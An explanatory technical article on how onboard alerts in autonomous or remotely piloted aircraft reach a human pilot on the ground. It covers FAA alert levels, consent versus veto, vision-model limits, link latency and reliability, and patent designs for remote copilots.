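# Remote pilot oversight of autonomous aircraft: how onboard alerts reach a human on the ground

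## What a remote pilot oversees, and the terms used

A remote pilot is a person on the ground who is responsible for an aircraft in flight and can command it. A hobbyist steers a model aeroplane by radio, but software steers the cargo aircraft that the Californian companies Joby Aviation and Reliable Robotics are testing. Their remote pilot mostly watches, talks to air traffic control and steps in if something goes wrong. Detecting a problem from the ground takes a good deal of equipment.

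In 2023 Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna 208B Caravan, a small cargo aeroplane, out of Hollister Municipal Airport in California and back with nobody on board. The pilot Danah Tommalieh supervised the 12-minute flight from 50 miles away, Aerospace Testing International reported. Photographs in New Atlas show the remote pilot's equipment: a computer screen, a mouse and a keyboard.

Suppose that on the way back in, a camera on the Caravan had detected a maintenance truck standing on the runway. The camera here stands for any onboard system that finds something a pilot should know about. Analysis software on the aircraft uses the picture to report an object on the runway and its distance. This finding goes to the automation that flies the aircraft, which may break off the landing. It also goes to the ground over the control link, or C2 link in standards, the radio connection that carries commands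 up and aircraft data down. For its current Caravan, Reliable Robotics builds this link from two satellite networks, with ground radios for busy areas such as airports, according to Oxford (2026), in *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System*. The remote pilot station, which consists of the screens, speakers and controls on the ground, presents the finding as a symbol, a line of text or a tone. Tommalieh then has to notice it, understand it and decide what to do, and any command she gives travels back up the same link. Each leg adds latency, the delay between a signal leaving one end and arriving at the other. If the link breaks for long enough, a condition known as lost link, the aircraft follows a preset plan.

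### Who flies, who watches, who may override

People on the ground oversee aircraft in three main arrangements. An override (last column) is a human command that cancels or changes what the automation is doing.

| Arrangement | Who flies | Who watches | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board, remote copilot on the ground | The pilot on board, with automation | Both people | Either person may override the automation; the pilot on board may also override the remote copilot |
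| One remote pilot, one aircraft | Automation | The remote pilot | The remote pilot |
| One supervisor, several aircraft | Automation on each aircraft | The supervisor, mainly when something calls for attention | The supervisor, for whichever aircraft needs it |

The first row follows a patent application, *Integration of Copilot Replacement Systems and AI Control Systems* (2026), which proposes to let one pilot fly an aircraft built for two. A remote copilot would see the instruments and the view through the windshield by camera, and would talk to the pilot by headset. If the pilot collapsed, the remote copilot would land the aircraft using software that imitates the radio signals of an instrument landing system. The pilot on board could also shut the remote copilot out or cut the link, for instance if an intruder had broken into it. This would protect against an attack from the ground,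 but it would also let a confused or malicious pilot remove the person meant to help. The design remains a proposal, and IPAuthor's patent-tracking page of the same title lists Innovative Solutions & Support as the owner and shows the application still under examination in April 2026.

The second arrangement is already in use. On Joby's converted Caravan, the remote pilot is the pilot in command and supervises the flight, updates the flight plan and speaks to air traffic control, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026). In September 2026 the aircraft flew 3,199 miles across the United States in stages, supervised from as far as 2,323 miles away. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports the company's statement that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs. This is good evidence that the automation can fly the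 route, but weaker evidence about remote oversight, because the safety pilot had a full view and working controls and could have caught whatever the remote pilot missed. Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan at Albuquerque in autumn 2026, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*.

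The FAA calls the third arrangement "one pilot to many", though it means a group of people managing a larger group of aircraft. The crewing experiments address how many aircraft one person can handle.

"Automation flies" is a coarse description, and FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) objects to it. Designers automate particular tasks, the agency argues, and a broad label such as "autonomous aircraft" gives a regulator nothing to set requirements for. It sorts the automation of each task into four categories:

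- Assistive automation helps a pilot who performs the task.
- Supervised automation performs the task while a pilot monitors it, ready to correct it or take over.
- Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task in the rest.
- Autonomous automation performs the task with no monitoring and gives the pilot no means of performing it.

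A single aircraft can mix these categories. It might hold its altitude without monitoring but need a person to monitor the landing. A supervisor with several aircraft cannot monitor every task on all of them at once, so the third arrangement pushes designers towards the last two categories.

### Consent and veto

For any single action, a human is in the loop if the machine waits for consent before it acts, and on the loop if the machine acts unless the human stops it.

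In the truck example, the alert reads "vehicle on runway". If Tommalieh is in the loop, the alert comes with a yes-or-no request to go around (abandon the landing and climb away). If she does not answer, the aircraft keeps descending towards the truck, unless the designers have given it another default. If she is on the loop, the same alert comes with a notice that the aircraft is about to go around or has begun to, and she can cancel. The aircraft climbs if she does not answer.

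Delay also has different effects in the two cases. If consent is late, the aircraft gets closer to the truck before it acts. If a veto is late, the aircraft begins a go-around that may have been unnecessary, which is usually the less serious mistake, though not if another aircraft is overhead. During a lost link neither answer can arrive, so an aircraft that needs consent cannot act. For this reason Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA chapter from about 2016 on the human side of remote flying, expects that future remotely piloted aircraft will need to be able to make last-moment maneuvers to avoid collisions on their own.

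Published descriptions often leave the human's role vague. In the patent application, the controller notifies the remote pilot of actions that it has initiated or will initiate, and either pilot may override them by voice, on a display or with a physical control. That puts the human on the loop, but when the notice comes after the action, the pilot can only undo the action. Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026) describes detect-and-avoid equipment that "autonomously mitigates traffic conflicts". Such equipment finds other aircraft and works out how to keep clear of them. The quoted description could apply to a system with or without a human veto.

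Aviation also has no standard terminology for automation, as the FAA acknowledges. Hobbs uses "human-in-the-loop" for a pilot who steers continuously by hand, as opposed to one who supervises.

### Warning, caution, advisory

Alerts also differ in urgency. The US rule on flight crew alerts in large transport aeroplanes, reproduced in FAA (2022), reserves "warning" for conditions that require immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution requires immediate awareness and a response afterwards. For an advisory, the rule requires awareness but omits the word "immediate" (CustomsMobile, *Flightcrew alerting*). Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) describes the three terms as generally consistent across regulatory material, which makes them more reliable than any of the "loop" terms.

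At Hollister, a truck on the runway might trigger a warning if the Caravan is seconds from touching down, but a caution if the Caravan is still three minutes out and Tommalieh has time to ask someone at the airport to move the truck. Losing one satellite connection while the others still work might trigger an advisory. The designers of a real aircraft would assign these levels themselves, and separate design rules cover the colours and sounds. The levels were developed for crews who sit within reach of the controls. For a remote pilot, an "immediate" response has to include the time it takes for the alert to arrive over the link and the command to return, so a condition that merits a caution in the cockpit may need a warning on the ground.

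A false alarm is an alert raised when the condition it reports is absent, such as when the "truck" is a shadow. A nuisance alert is correct but requires no action, such as when the truck is real but is driving off the runway well before the Caravan arrives.

### What the person on the ground lacks

A pilot in a cockpit can hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence and see ice gathering on the windshield. Hobbs points out that a remote pilot has none of these cues and relies almost entirely on visual displays, often as text. A camera helps, but may give only a narrow "soda straw" view.

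One remote pilot told Hobbs and his fellow researchers about a flight in which the throttle stuck and the aircraft climbed through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. The pilot would have felt the climb in a cockpit, but was on the ground, reading delayed data on digital gauges. "I couldn't determine if it was still climbing", the pilot recalled, until the aircraft was 300 feet too high.

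Remote pilots probably lose more than a list of missing senses suggests. *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008) argues that in a cockpit the senses reinforce one another, often without the pilot being aware of it, which helps the pilot diagnose a problem quickly. A pilot who hears the engine change pitch, for example, looks at the right gauge. A remote pilot has the gauge but no particular reason to look at it, so an alert has to draw the pilot's attention as well as report the fault.

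Hobbs considers artificial sound or vibration a possible way for stations to restore the missing cues, but wants research into which cues would justify their cost. *Sensational Development* (Darby, 2012) summarizes a later experiment by Williams, which suggests that more sensory information may not improve a remote pilot's performance. Hobbs also thinks that a remote pilot with a well-designed traffic display will almost certainly know more about nearby aircraft than a cockpit pilot who has only the window.

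The remote pilot also controls the aircraft over a radio link, whereas a cockpit pilot is connected to it by cables or onboard wiring. According to Hobbs, a command takes about a tenth of a second to go up from a nearby antenna, and the round trip by satellite takes a second or more. The remote pilot can also lose the link by accident, by selecting a wrong frequency, knocking a cable loose or letting a security lock close the screen.

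### Written rules and trained models

Most aircraft software is conventional. Engineers write down what it must do, and programmers write instructions that do it. A low-oil-pressure alert, for example, compares the measured pressure with a limit. Anyone with the documents can read the limit, ask whether it is right, and test the program just above and below it.

Nobody can write a comparable rule for what a truck looks like to a camera, so developers use machine learning. They collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes how such a system can guide a landing. A trained detector finds the runway in the camera image and crops the picture around it. Another step predicts features such as the runway's four corners, and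 the system uses these to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the runway. An early mistake affects the later steps. If the crop cuts off a corner, for example, they have to work without it. SAE International's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) describes research software that Airbus showed in June 2026. It also reads runway features from onboard cameras, as an extra and independent source of position. Spotting a truck on the runway is probably harder than finding the runway, because obstacles don't follow standard patterns as runways do.

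The difficulty starts with the specification, because the training images determine what a requirement such as "detect any vehicle on the runway" means in low sun, in rain or at two miles. In effect, the images are part of the specification, along with the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Outsiders can seldom inspect either the images or the domain. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on datasets for automated landing, accepts that landing by vision alone is technically feasible, but finds that published work typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describes its data or operating conditions in detail.

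Checking a trained model is hard for a related reason. An engineer can test a limit with values on either side of it, but a trained model has no such visible boundary, and no test set contains every possible image. Conformal prediction, the statistical method in the title of the runway paper, partly addresses this. Developers run the detector on *n* labelled images not used in training and record how far each predicted box would have to grow to contain the whole runway. They sort these margins from smallest to largest, take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and enlarge every future box by that amount. A new box will then contain the runway with a probability of at least 1 − *α*, or 95 per cent when *α* is 0.05. This guarantee is an average over many images, and it holds only if the new images come from the same kind of conditions as the old ones. It would not hold, for example,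 if there were smoke over the runway and the labelled images had none. *LARD 2.0* also cites work on monitoring a vision system's consistency in flight and on proving mathematically how a model responds to disturbances, though such a proof covers only the disturbances that someone has specified.

The FAA's "supervised" category presumes that the pilot, here a person on the ground, can recognise when the automation performs badly. A cockpit pilot can check an alert about a truck on the runway by looking out of the window, but a remote pilot can check it only if the station also shows the camera image. If the model misses the truck, the remote pilot gets no alert, so the absence of an alert may mean that the runway is clear or that the detector has failed. Researchers use the term automation bias for the habit of following automated advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, without adequate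 checking.

### Kinds of evidence

Design documents and patents show what engineers intend an alert to do, but not whether it works. Flight measurements of the radio link give real delays and interruptions, but only for one radio in one region. Pilot-in-the-loop simulations, in which real pilots respond to simulated flights, can time reactions and count errors, but the pilots know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen. The term "pilot-in-the-loop" does not indicate who holds authority. Crewing studies use similar methods to find out what changes when a copilot moves to the ground or a supervisor takes on more aircraft. Accident reports reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate, but they cannot by themselves give a failure rate, because flights on which an alert worked rarely produce a report. Aviation rules establish what the law requires of the human overseer, but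 not whether a person can do it in the seconds available.

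## How an alert travels from the aircraft's computer to a display or speaker

When a camera detects a truck on the runway, for example, software on the aircraft must determine whether to issue an alert and how to rank it against any others. The alert then travels over the control link to a screen or speaker. The remote pilot acknowledges it and may send a command, and the aircraft should then report that it has carried out the command. A fault at any step can delay the message, lose it or change its meaning.

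US patent application 2026/0050260, *Integration of Copilot Replacement Systems and AI Control Systems*, published in February 2026, describes most of this chain. The design combines a "copilot replacement system", which provides the connection to a remote copilot, with an AI control system. The AI control system includes a vision system for images, a language system for speech and text, and an autonomous controller that decides what to do and operates the aircraft. The application reports no tests, and it does not show that the design works or that anyone uses it. It also qualifies most features with "may" or "can", so it covers many possible aircraft.

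### Sensing and analysis

The vision system receives data from ordinary and infrared cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and millimetre-wave radar. It may also receive images from equipment near the runway or on other aircraft. A convolutional neural network, a trained model commonly used to analyse images, draws a box around each object and labels it as, for example, an aircraft, a bird or smoke. Obstacles on a runway can include deer and vehicles.

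Dirt on the lens or a low sun can keep a truck from showing up in the camera's pictures. The detection model can also miss the truck or misclassify it. If the model labels it as an aircraft, for example, the remote pilot might try to radio an aircraft that isn't there. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring the model to find the truck in several pictures in a row, but this delays the alert by 0.4 seconds after the first sighting if the model needs three pictures and the camera takes five a second.

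Cameras may also film the inside of the aircraft, including one pointed at the instrument panel. Software checks that camera's picture for warning lights and abnormal readings. This method is indirect, because the instruments have already turned measurements into lights and needle positions, and the software has to recover the measurements from a picture. Glare or the pilot's arm could spoil the reading. The application describes an alternative that would avoid this problem, a direct data connection to the instruments.

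The language system converts radio calls to text, sorts them into types such as clearances and weather updates, and extracts instructions such as a new altitude. The applicants suggest using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, further trained on aviation text. The autonomous controller could then compare an instruction from air traffic control with the flight plan and report a mismatch. A mistake here may be harder to notice than a missed truck. If the system transcribes "heading one five zero" as "one nine zero", it produces a fluent sentence with the wrong number, and a pilot who did not hear the original call has no reason to doubt it. The proposed log of radio calls would mainly help afterwards.

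The vision system sends its findings to both the autonomous controller and the language system, which reports them to the pilots. The controller may therefore act on a box with coordinates while the remote copilot reads a sentence such as "obstacle on runway". If the language system omits something or words it badly, the copilot judges a different finding from the one the controller acted on. Filling in a fixed template from the controller's own data would reduce this risk.

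### Deciding what deserves an alert

A detector usually gives a score, and the designer chooses how high the score must be to trigger an alert. Suppose the score is the probability *p* that a truck is on the runway. Let *M* be the harm from missing a real truck and *F* the harm from a false alarm. An alert is worth giving when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 per cent.

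A threshold this low lets more false alerts through. Of the alerts with a score of exactly 1 per cent, 99 out of 100 would be false. *F* also rises with repetition, because a pilot who has seen many false alarms is slower to believe the next alert. The FAA warns in AC 25.1322-1, its guidance on cockpit alerts, that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and may lead them to ignore a real one. The calculation also assumes that the score is a true probability, so that nine in ten findings with a score of 0.9 are real. Training does not guarantee this, so developers have to check it on labelled images.

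The FAA wants alerts only for abnormal conditions that the crew need to know about. The failure of one sensor among several may not need an alert, but the failure of the only sensor does. On the Caravan, losing one of two forward cameras might therefore not trigger an alert, but losing both would need one, because the remote pilot could otherwise see nothing on the screen and assume the runway was empty.

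### Cockpit rules for ranking and presenting alerts

AC 25.1322-1 is an advisory circular, so it describes one acceptable way to meet a rule but is not mandatory. It dates from 2010, and the FAA's website lists it as active. The rule it explains, 14 CFR 25.1322, defines the three alert levels. As printed in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the rule requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do. The crew must be able to notice and understand each alert even when several arrive together, and the alert must disappear when the condition ends.

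The rule also fixes the colours and requires warnings and cautions to reach at least two of three senses: sight, hearing and touch. A pilot looking away from the panel can then still hear a tone. The table combines these requirements with the arrangements the FAA recommends in the circular. The circular calls the most urgent warnings, such as those for ground proximity, "time-critical".

| Priority | Alert | Colour | How it gets the crew's attention |
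|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-critical warning | Red | Its own voice message or tone, with its own visual message in each pilot's main field of view |
| 2 | Other warning | Red | Typically a master light, a text message and a sound |
| 3 | Caution | Amber or yellow | Typically the same elements as a warning |
| 4 | Advisory | Any except red or green | Usually text alone, in a place that the crew check regularly |

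Zuo et al. propose that engineers rank cockpit alarms by scoring each one on several criteria, weighting the criteria, and combining the results into one list. Such a list would make the designers' reasoning easier to inspect, but it would need different scores for different phases of flight, because an alert's priority can change between phases.

Ranking can also delay an alert. The FAA recommends that the cockpit finish each sound alert before starting the next. A caution that arrives during a six-second spoken caution would wait up to six seconds. A more urgent alert must interrupt if waiting would make the crew respond too late, and the interrupted alert may repeat afterwards if the condition that triggered it persists.

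A screen may not have room for every alert. The most urgent or most recent can go at the top of its category, and an overflow symbol should show how many alerts are hidden and how urgent they are. The FAA also allows "collector" messages, which replace several alerts with one. For example, if two hydraulic systems fail, a single message can direct the crew to the double-failure procedure they need, while two separate messages might lead them to the procedure for a single failure.

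An inhibit prevents an alert from appearing when it should not, for example when it would distract the crew at a dangerous moment. Either the system or the crew can apply one. The crew can also silence an alert that has already appeared or clear its text from the screen, but the FAA wants them to be able to recall the text while the condition lasts. When a fault in the alerting system causes an alert, the rule requires a way to suppress the attention-getting part. The control for this must not be easy to use by accident or habit, and the cockpit must show clearly that someone has used it.

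These precautions matter because pilots do silence alerts that annoy them. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes an FAA notice about terrain warning systems. Pilots who fly low on purpose get many nuisance alerts and may switch off the sound. If the weather then worsens and they lose track of where they are, they can fly into the ground without a spoken warning.

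### Across the link to the station

*Integration of Copilot Replacement Systems and AI Control Systems* describes a computer, called a data concentrator, that collects data from the aircraft's systems and passes it to a communications system, which sends it to the ground along with the camera pictures. The proposed design uses two fast satellite connections, with a high-frequency radio or another satellite connection as a backup. The backup radio may carry only low-resolution pictures, so if both fast connections fail, the remote copilot might receive the words "obstacle on runway" but not a picture clear enough to check the warning.

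Even a working link can lose or delay a message. If the aircraft sends an alert only once, the alert can be lost in a brief interruption without anyone noticing. The aircraft can avoid this by repeating the alert until the station confirms receipt, or by regularly sending a full list of active alerts. Video takes up far more capacity than a text alert, so the communications system also needs to send alerts before video, or they may have to wait behind it.

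At the ground station, a converter splits the incoming data and turns it into symbols, graphics and text. *Copilot Replacement System and Related Methods* (2026), a related application from the same applicants, describes their design for the ground equipment. The copilot may choose which aircraft to connect to by typing its tail number. Showing this number next to each alert would reduce the risk of the copilot responding for the wrong aircraft.

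The application's layout puts eight windows on the copilot's display, including the windshield view, the flight instruments and a camera picture of the real instrument panel. The AI system's alerts can appear in one or more of these windows but have no fixed place. By contrast, the FAA recommends that cockpits have a single dedicated area for all warnings and cautions linked to a master light, with advisories in the same area.

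The copilot can use the camera picture to check the flight instruments on the screen against the real ones, though the two may briefly differ if the video takes longer to arrive than the data. The same delay can misplace markings on a video. If the station draws a box around a truck using newer position data on an older picture, the box may miss the truck. The aircraft can avoid this by drawing the box before it sends the picture, so that the box and the truck arrive together.

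### What a remote pilot station has to add

The cockpit rule does not cover remote pilot stations, and many uncrewed aircraft were not designed to meet such rules. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), Bill Kaliardos of the FAA said that designers had based many existing systems on different assumptions from those used for crewed aircraft. He considered the state of the art closer to experimental aircraft than to production models and wanted standards that would make the systems predictable.

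Some cockpit requirements do not work unchanged on the ground. The rule requires an alert to disappear when the condition ends, but during a lost link the station receives no data showing whether it has ended. The station might remove the truck alert because no new data confirms it, or keep the alert on the screen long after the truck has gone. It would be better to keep the alert, label it as the last known state and show its age. The station also needs an alert for the lost link, and should show the plan that the aircraft will follow until the link returns. It must also account for link losses that start at the station. According to Hobbs's NASA chapter, a remote pilot can lose the link by knocking a cable loose or letting the screen lock.

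The FAA also wants sound alerts to start at the same moment for both pilots. When one pilot is on board and the other is connected by satellite, this is impossible unless the aircraft delays the alert in the cockpit, which would do more harm than good. The remote copilot will therefore hear the alert later, perhaps while the pilot on board is already talking about it. If the pilot on board silences the alert quickly, it should not be silenced on the ground until the copilot has heard it.

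Marcie Langelier of the US Navy described a more drastic change at the same workshop. The Navy planned to install the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system on its Triton, a large uncrewed aircraft. Aircraft can close on each other so fast that the Navy decided to put the system on board and let it act automatically. The operator should learn of the maneuver, and of any departure from the planned flight path, as soon as possible afterwards. Langelier also suggested that the station might take some control away from the operator during the event, and even grey out information. This would keep the operator from interfering with a maneuver already under way, but also from correcting a bad one.

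### Screen or speech

A screen can show several facts at once, including exact numbers, and keep them visible until the remote pilot has time to read them. It can also show the camera picture that supports an alert. But it only works if the pilot is looking at it. The FAA recommends that a master alert light take up at least one degree of the pilot's view, or about 0.6 inches at a distance of 36 inches. Cockpit designers know roughly where pilots will look, but a remote pilot may have several monitors and be reading a chart on one when the alert appears on another.

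A spoken alert reaches a pilot who is not looking at the screen, and it can name the problem, whereas pilots have to learn what a tone means. Research cited by the FAA suggests using fewer than ten different tones, so speech also helps by avoiding the need to add more. The FAA advises against an alarmed voice, which crews from different cultures may interpret differently. It also recommends that the spoken words match the on-screen text where practical, so that the pilot does not mistake one alert for two.

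Spoken alerts take time and leave the pilot nothing to reread. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word alert lasts four seconds, and a pilot who misses a word has to wait for a repeat. Speech also competes with the radio. In the application, a single headset can carry the voice of the pilot on board, calls from air traffic control and other aircraft, and messages from the aircraft's systems. The FAA's "one sound at a time" guidance puts alerts in order, but it doesn't cover calls from air traffic controllers, and the station cannot make controllers wait.

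The station can hold a spoken alert until the radio is quiet, which may take too long, or play it while the controller is talking, which may make the pilot miss both messages. For a truck on the runway it should probably interrupt, because the controller can repeat a missed clearance. For an advisory it should use only the screen. The applicants point out that their language system can process several radio calls at once and pass the contents on to the pilots. This would help if the system displayed the calls as text, but reading them all aloud would lengthen the queue of spoken messages.

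The language system might mistake a remote copilot's radio call for a voice command to the aircraft, for example when the copilot says "going around" to inform the tower. A separate button for commands, or a fixed phrase that pilots never use on the radio, would reduce this risk.

### Notices before and after an action

The language system can ask the pilots to approve an action before the controller takes it. For example, when the controller reports a planned change to the flight path, the system passes this on and requests approval. Either pilot may approve, refuse or modify the action. The system may also tell the pilots about an action the controller has already begun, and ask them to confirm that it was appropriate or cancel it.

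The two notices may differ by only a word or two, but they leave the pilot with different choices. After "I intend to go around", the pilot can refuse and keep the aircraft on its approach. By the time the notice reads "I am going around", the engine is at high power and the aircraft is climbing away from the runway. Cancelling then may leave it too high to land, so the pilot instead has to choose how far to climb and where to fly next. A station that showed the same "cancel" button in both cases would wrongly suggest that the pilot can always return the aircraft to its approach.

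A request for approval also needs a time limit and a default action if nobody answers, but the application specifies neither. It does propose varying the controller's authority with the situation. In one example, the controller normally looks for an emergency landing site under the pilots' full oversight. If the pilot on board collapses and the fast link fails, the controller may gain enough authority to land at the site, though the remote copilot might still override it through the slower backup connection.

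A voice override leaves the pilot's hands free but depends on the language system to recognise the words. A screen can show which action the pilot is cancelling, but the pilot has to find the right option. A pilot can press a physical button without reading anything. Using any of these controls from the ground sends a message over a link to the aircraft, and the message can arrive late or not at all, a risk that an onboard pilot's button doesn't have.

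All three may also share a weakness, because in some versions of the design the language system that composes the notices also handles input from touchscreens and buttons. A single failure could then remove both the explanation of an action and the means of stopping it. The FAA asks makers of transport aeroplanes to look for failures that disable both a function and its alert. The applicants allow for overrides that bypass the shared interface, and a cautious designer would include one.

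When the remote pilot gives a command, the station should distinguish three events: the station has sent the command, the aircraft has received it, and the aircraft has carried it out. An electronic receipt proves only that an onboard computer has the command, so it would have been little help to Hobbs's remote pilot with the stuck throttle. For a go-around, the best confirmation is the aircraft's own timestamped measurements of rising altitude and engine power.

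### When the two pilots disagree

The pilot on board can disconnect the remote copilot or limit what the copilot can do, for example by letting the copilot read checklists and monitor instruments but not change the flight path. The related application, *Copilot Replacement System and Related Methods*, includes a claim that covers ending the connection in response to an override command.

*Integration of Copilot Replacement Systems and AI Control Systems* gives no rule for handling conflicting orders to the controller. Suppose the pilot on board tells it to continue the landing and the remote copilot tells it to go around. If the controller followed the latest order, each pilot could keep reversing the other. The pilot on board can end the conflict by restricting or disconnecting the copilot, but the copilot may have been right. If the pilot on board then collapses after cutting the link,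 the paper describes no way for the ground to restore it, and the aircraft would depend on its automatic landing function.

An earlier application by Shavit (US 2018/0290729) comes closer to an answer. In February 2026, a US patent examiner cited it when rejecting all 15 claims of the newer application, according to the patent-tracking page for *Integration of Copilot Replacement Systems and AI Control Systems*. In Shavit's design, the remote pilot flies the aircraft during cruise while the pilot on board rests. In one mode, either pilot can take control immediately without the other's consent. If both ask at the same time, the pilot on board may have priority. That rule doesn't stop two pilots who ask a second apart from repeatedly taking control from each other.

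In Shavit's system, if the aircraft stops receiving the expected signals from the ground while the remote pilot is flying, its computer takes over and warns at least the pilot on board. After about a minute, the computer may begin to deal with emergencies such as a loss of cabin pressure. If neither pilot has taken control after about five minutes, it treats the pilot on board as unable to fly and the link as down, flies the aircraft toward the nearest suitable airport and broadcasts its plan on the emergency radio frequency.

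The examiner found that Shavit already disclosed nine of the claims, and that the other six were obvious from Shavit combined with either Bosworth's or Iskrev's application. When Bosworth's system detects possible pilot incapacitation, it asks the pilot to confirm this before it acts, and it may alert the ground. Iskrev's application describes an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera to find its landing place. Some of the examiner's comparisons are loose. For example, the examiner matched the language system's monitoring of communications with Shavit's test for a lost signal, which doesn't analyze language. The rejection was not final, and it concerned whether the ideas were new, not whether they are safe.

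### The truck alert as a message

The following example message and its numbers are invented. The Caravan is approaching the runway at a ground speed of 90 knots. Its camera finds a truck when the aircraft is 1.5 nautical miles, or 60 seconds, from the runway. The designers require the aircraft to begin any go-around at least 15 seconds before it reaches the runway, so it must begin within 45 seconds of the camera taking the picture.

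The remote pilot has less than the full 45 seconds to answer. Analysis takes 0.6 seconds, the link 0.7 and the station 0.2, so the picture is 1.5 seconds old when the alert appears. The pilot's answer then needs another second to reach the aircraft and take effect. If *T* is the time available from when the picture is taken, *a* is the picture's age when the alert appears and *u* is the delay before the answer takes effect, the pilot has *T* − *a* − *u*, or 45 − 1.5 − 1 = 42.5 seconds.

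| Part of the message | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Level and aircraft | WARNING, in red, with the Caravan's tail number |
| Finding | RUNWAY – NEAR END – VEHICLE |
| Confidence | HIGH: found in 3 of 3 pictures |
| Age of data | PICTURE 1.5 s OLD, next to the picture itself |
| Proposed action | WILL GO AROUND unless cancelled |
| Time left | ANSWER WITHIN 42 s, counting down |
| Override | CONTINUE APPROACH, or GO AROUND NOW |

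The finding follows the order that the FAA recommends for cockpit text: a general heading, then the location, then the condition. The speaker would play only "Runway, vehicle", because a spoken countdown would be out of date before the sentence ended. The pilot can check the confidence line against the picture. A bare "94 per cent" would mean little unless the developers had tested how often such scores are right, even though it would look more exact.

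The countdown has to start from the time the picture was taken, so the aircraft and the station need clocks that agree. If a link problem delays the message by another ten seconds, the pilot has 32.5 seconds left, but a station that started a 42-second count on arrival would show about ten seconds too many. The pilot's answer should also carry the alert's number and an expiry time. Otherwise, a delayed order to continue the approach might reach the aircraft after it had started to climb.

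If the camera detects the truck when the Caravan is only half a nautical mile out, the aircraft is 20 seconds from the runway and must begin any go-around within five seconds. The same delays leave the pilot 2.5 seconds to notice the alert, look at the picture and answer. The aircraft should then act before the pilot answers, and the message should show GOING AROUND and the time it began instead of a proposed action and a countdown. A choice of altitude and heading replaces the CONTINUE APPROACH option, and the screen shows the measured climb as confirmation.

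## Flight measurements of the radio link

The truck example allowed 0.7 seconds for the link to carry an alert to the ground. Most measured delays are shorter, although some satellite links take longer. The link's availability matters as well as its average delay, because an alert is useless if the link is down when the aircraft sends it.

### What the link carries

The control link carries commands, alerts, and the aircraft's position, speed and engine readings. It may also relay the remote pilot's conversations with air traffic control, in which case it connects the pilot's headset to an ordinary aviation radio on the aircraft.

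The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has adopted standards for the link that apply from 26 November 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) reproduces them as national rules. The standards restrict the link to tasks the remote pilot needs for safe and efficient flight, and an ICAO working document excludes payload communication (data for the job the aircraft is doing). Video of the runway from a forward camera would probably qualify, but video from a crop-survey camera would not.

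When messages compete for the link, flight control messages go first, then urgent detect-and-avoid messages, then air traffic control communications. Flight safety data come fourth and routine readings sixth. The list doesn't mention obstacles on runways. An alert about a truck on the runway would probably count as flight safety data and go after air traffic control communications, but the wait should be short because a few words of text need little capacity.

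Video needs a far higher data rate than control messages. *Mobile-Network Connected Drones* (2018) describes a standard assumption that control traffic consists of one 1,250-byte packet every 100 milliseconds, or 100 kilobits per second. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) reports about 5 megabits per second over both a private 5G network and a satellite link, 50 times as much, which leaves room for compressed video. *Reliability of Wi-Fi, LTE, and 5G-Based UAV RC Links in ISM Bands* (2025) cites an experiment in which frequent control messages overfilled the buffers on a drone's mobile connection and made both video and control less reliable. An aircraft that repeats an alert until the station confirms receipt should therefore pause between attempts.

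### Delay, availability, continuity and integrity

Standards specify four properties of a link. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025) takes its definitions from JARUS, a group of national regulators. They concern a "transaction", such as a command and its confirmation:

- Delay has two limits: a nominal time that 95 per cent of transactions should meet, and a longer expiration time, after which the sender should switch to another procedure.
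- Availability is the probability that a transaction can start when someone needs it.
- Continuity is the probability that a transaction finishes in time if the link was working when it started.
- Integrity is expressed as the probability that a completed transaction contains an error nobody has detected.

Availability fails if the Caravan has no satellite connection when its camera detects the truck. Continuity fails if the connection drops halfway through the alert. Integrity fails if the alert arrives on time but gives the wrong end of the runway, and the remote pilot would have no sign of the error.

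An alert arrives on time and intact with probability *A* × *C* × (1 − *E*), where *A* is the availability, *C* the continuity and *E* the probability of an undetected error. If *A* and *C* are both 0.999 and *E* is negligible, about one alert in 500 fails. Repeating the alert helps with a momentary fault, but not with one that lasts several minutes.

Integrity is usually the easiest of the four to protect. The Civil Aviation Authority proposes that the error checks in TCP/IP, the ordinary internet protocols, are adequate for lower-risk drone flights. TCP resends damaged or missing packets, which turns many errors into delays.

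ICAO's standards set no maximum delay in milliseconds. They require performance good enough for the airspace, and a document from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes ICAO's more detailed performance requirements as still in development. In the United States, the numbers come from DO-377B, *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for C2 Link Systems* (2023), published by the industry body RTCA. It covers the connection between the station and the aircraft, but not the content, priority or acknowledgement of the messages on it. A link could therefore comply with DO-377B even if the aircraft's software sent less urgent data before an alert.

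### AURA's voice relay test

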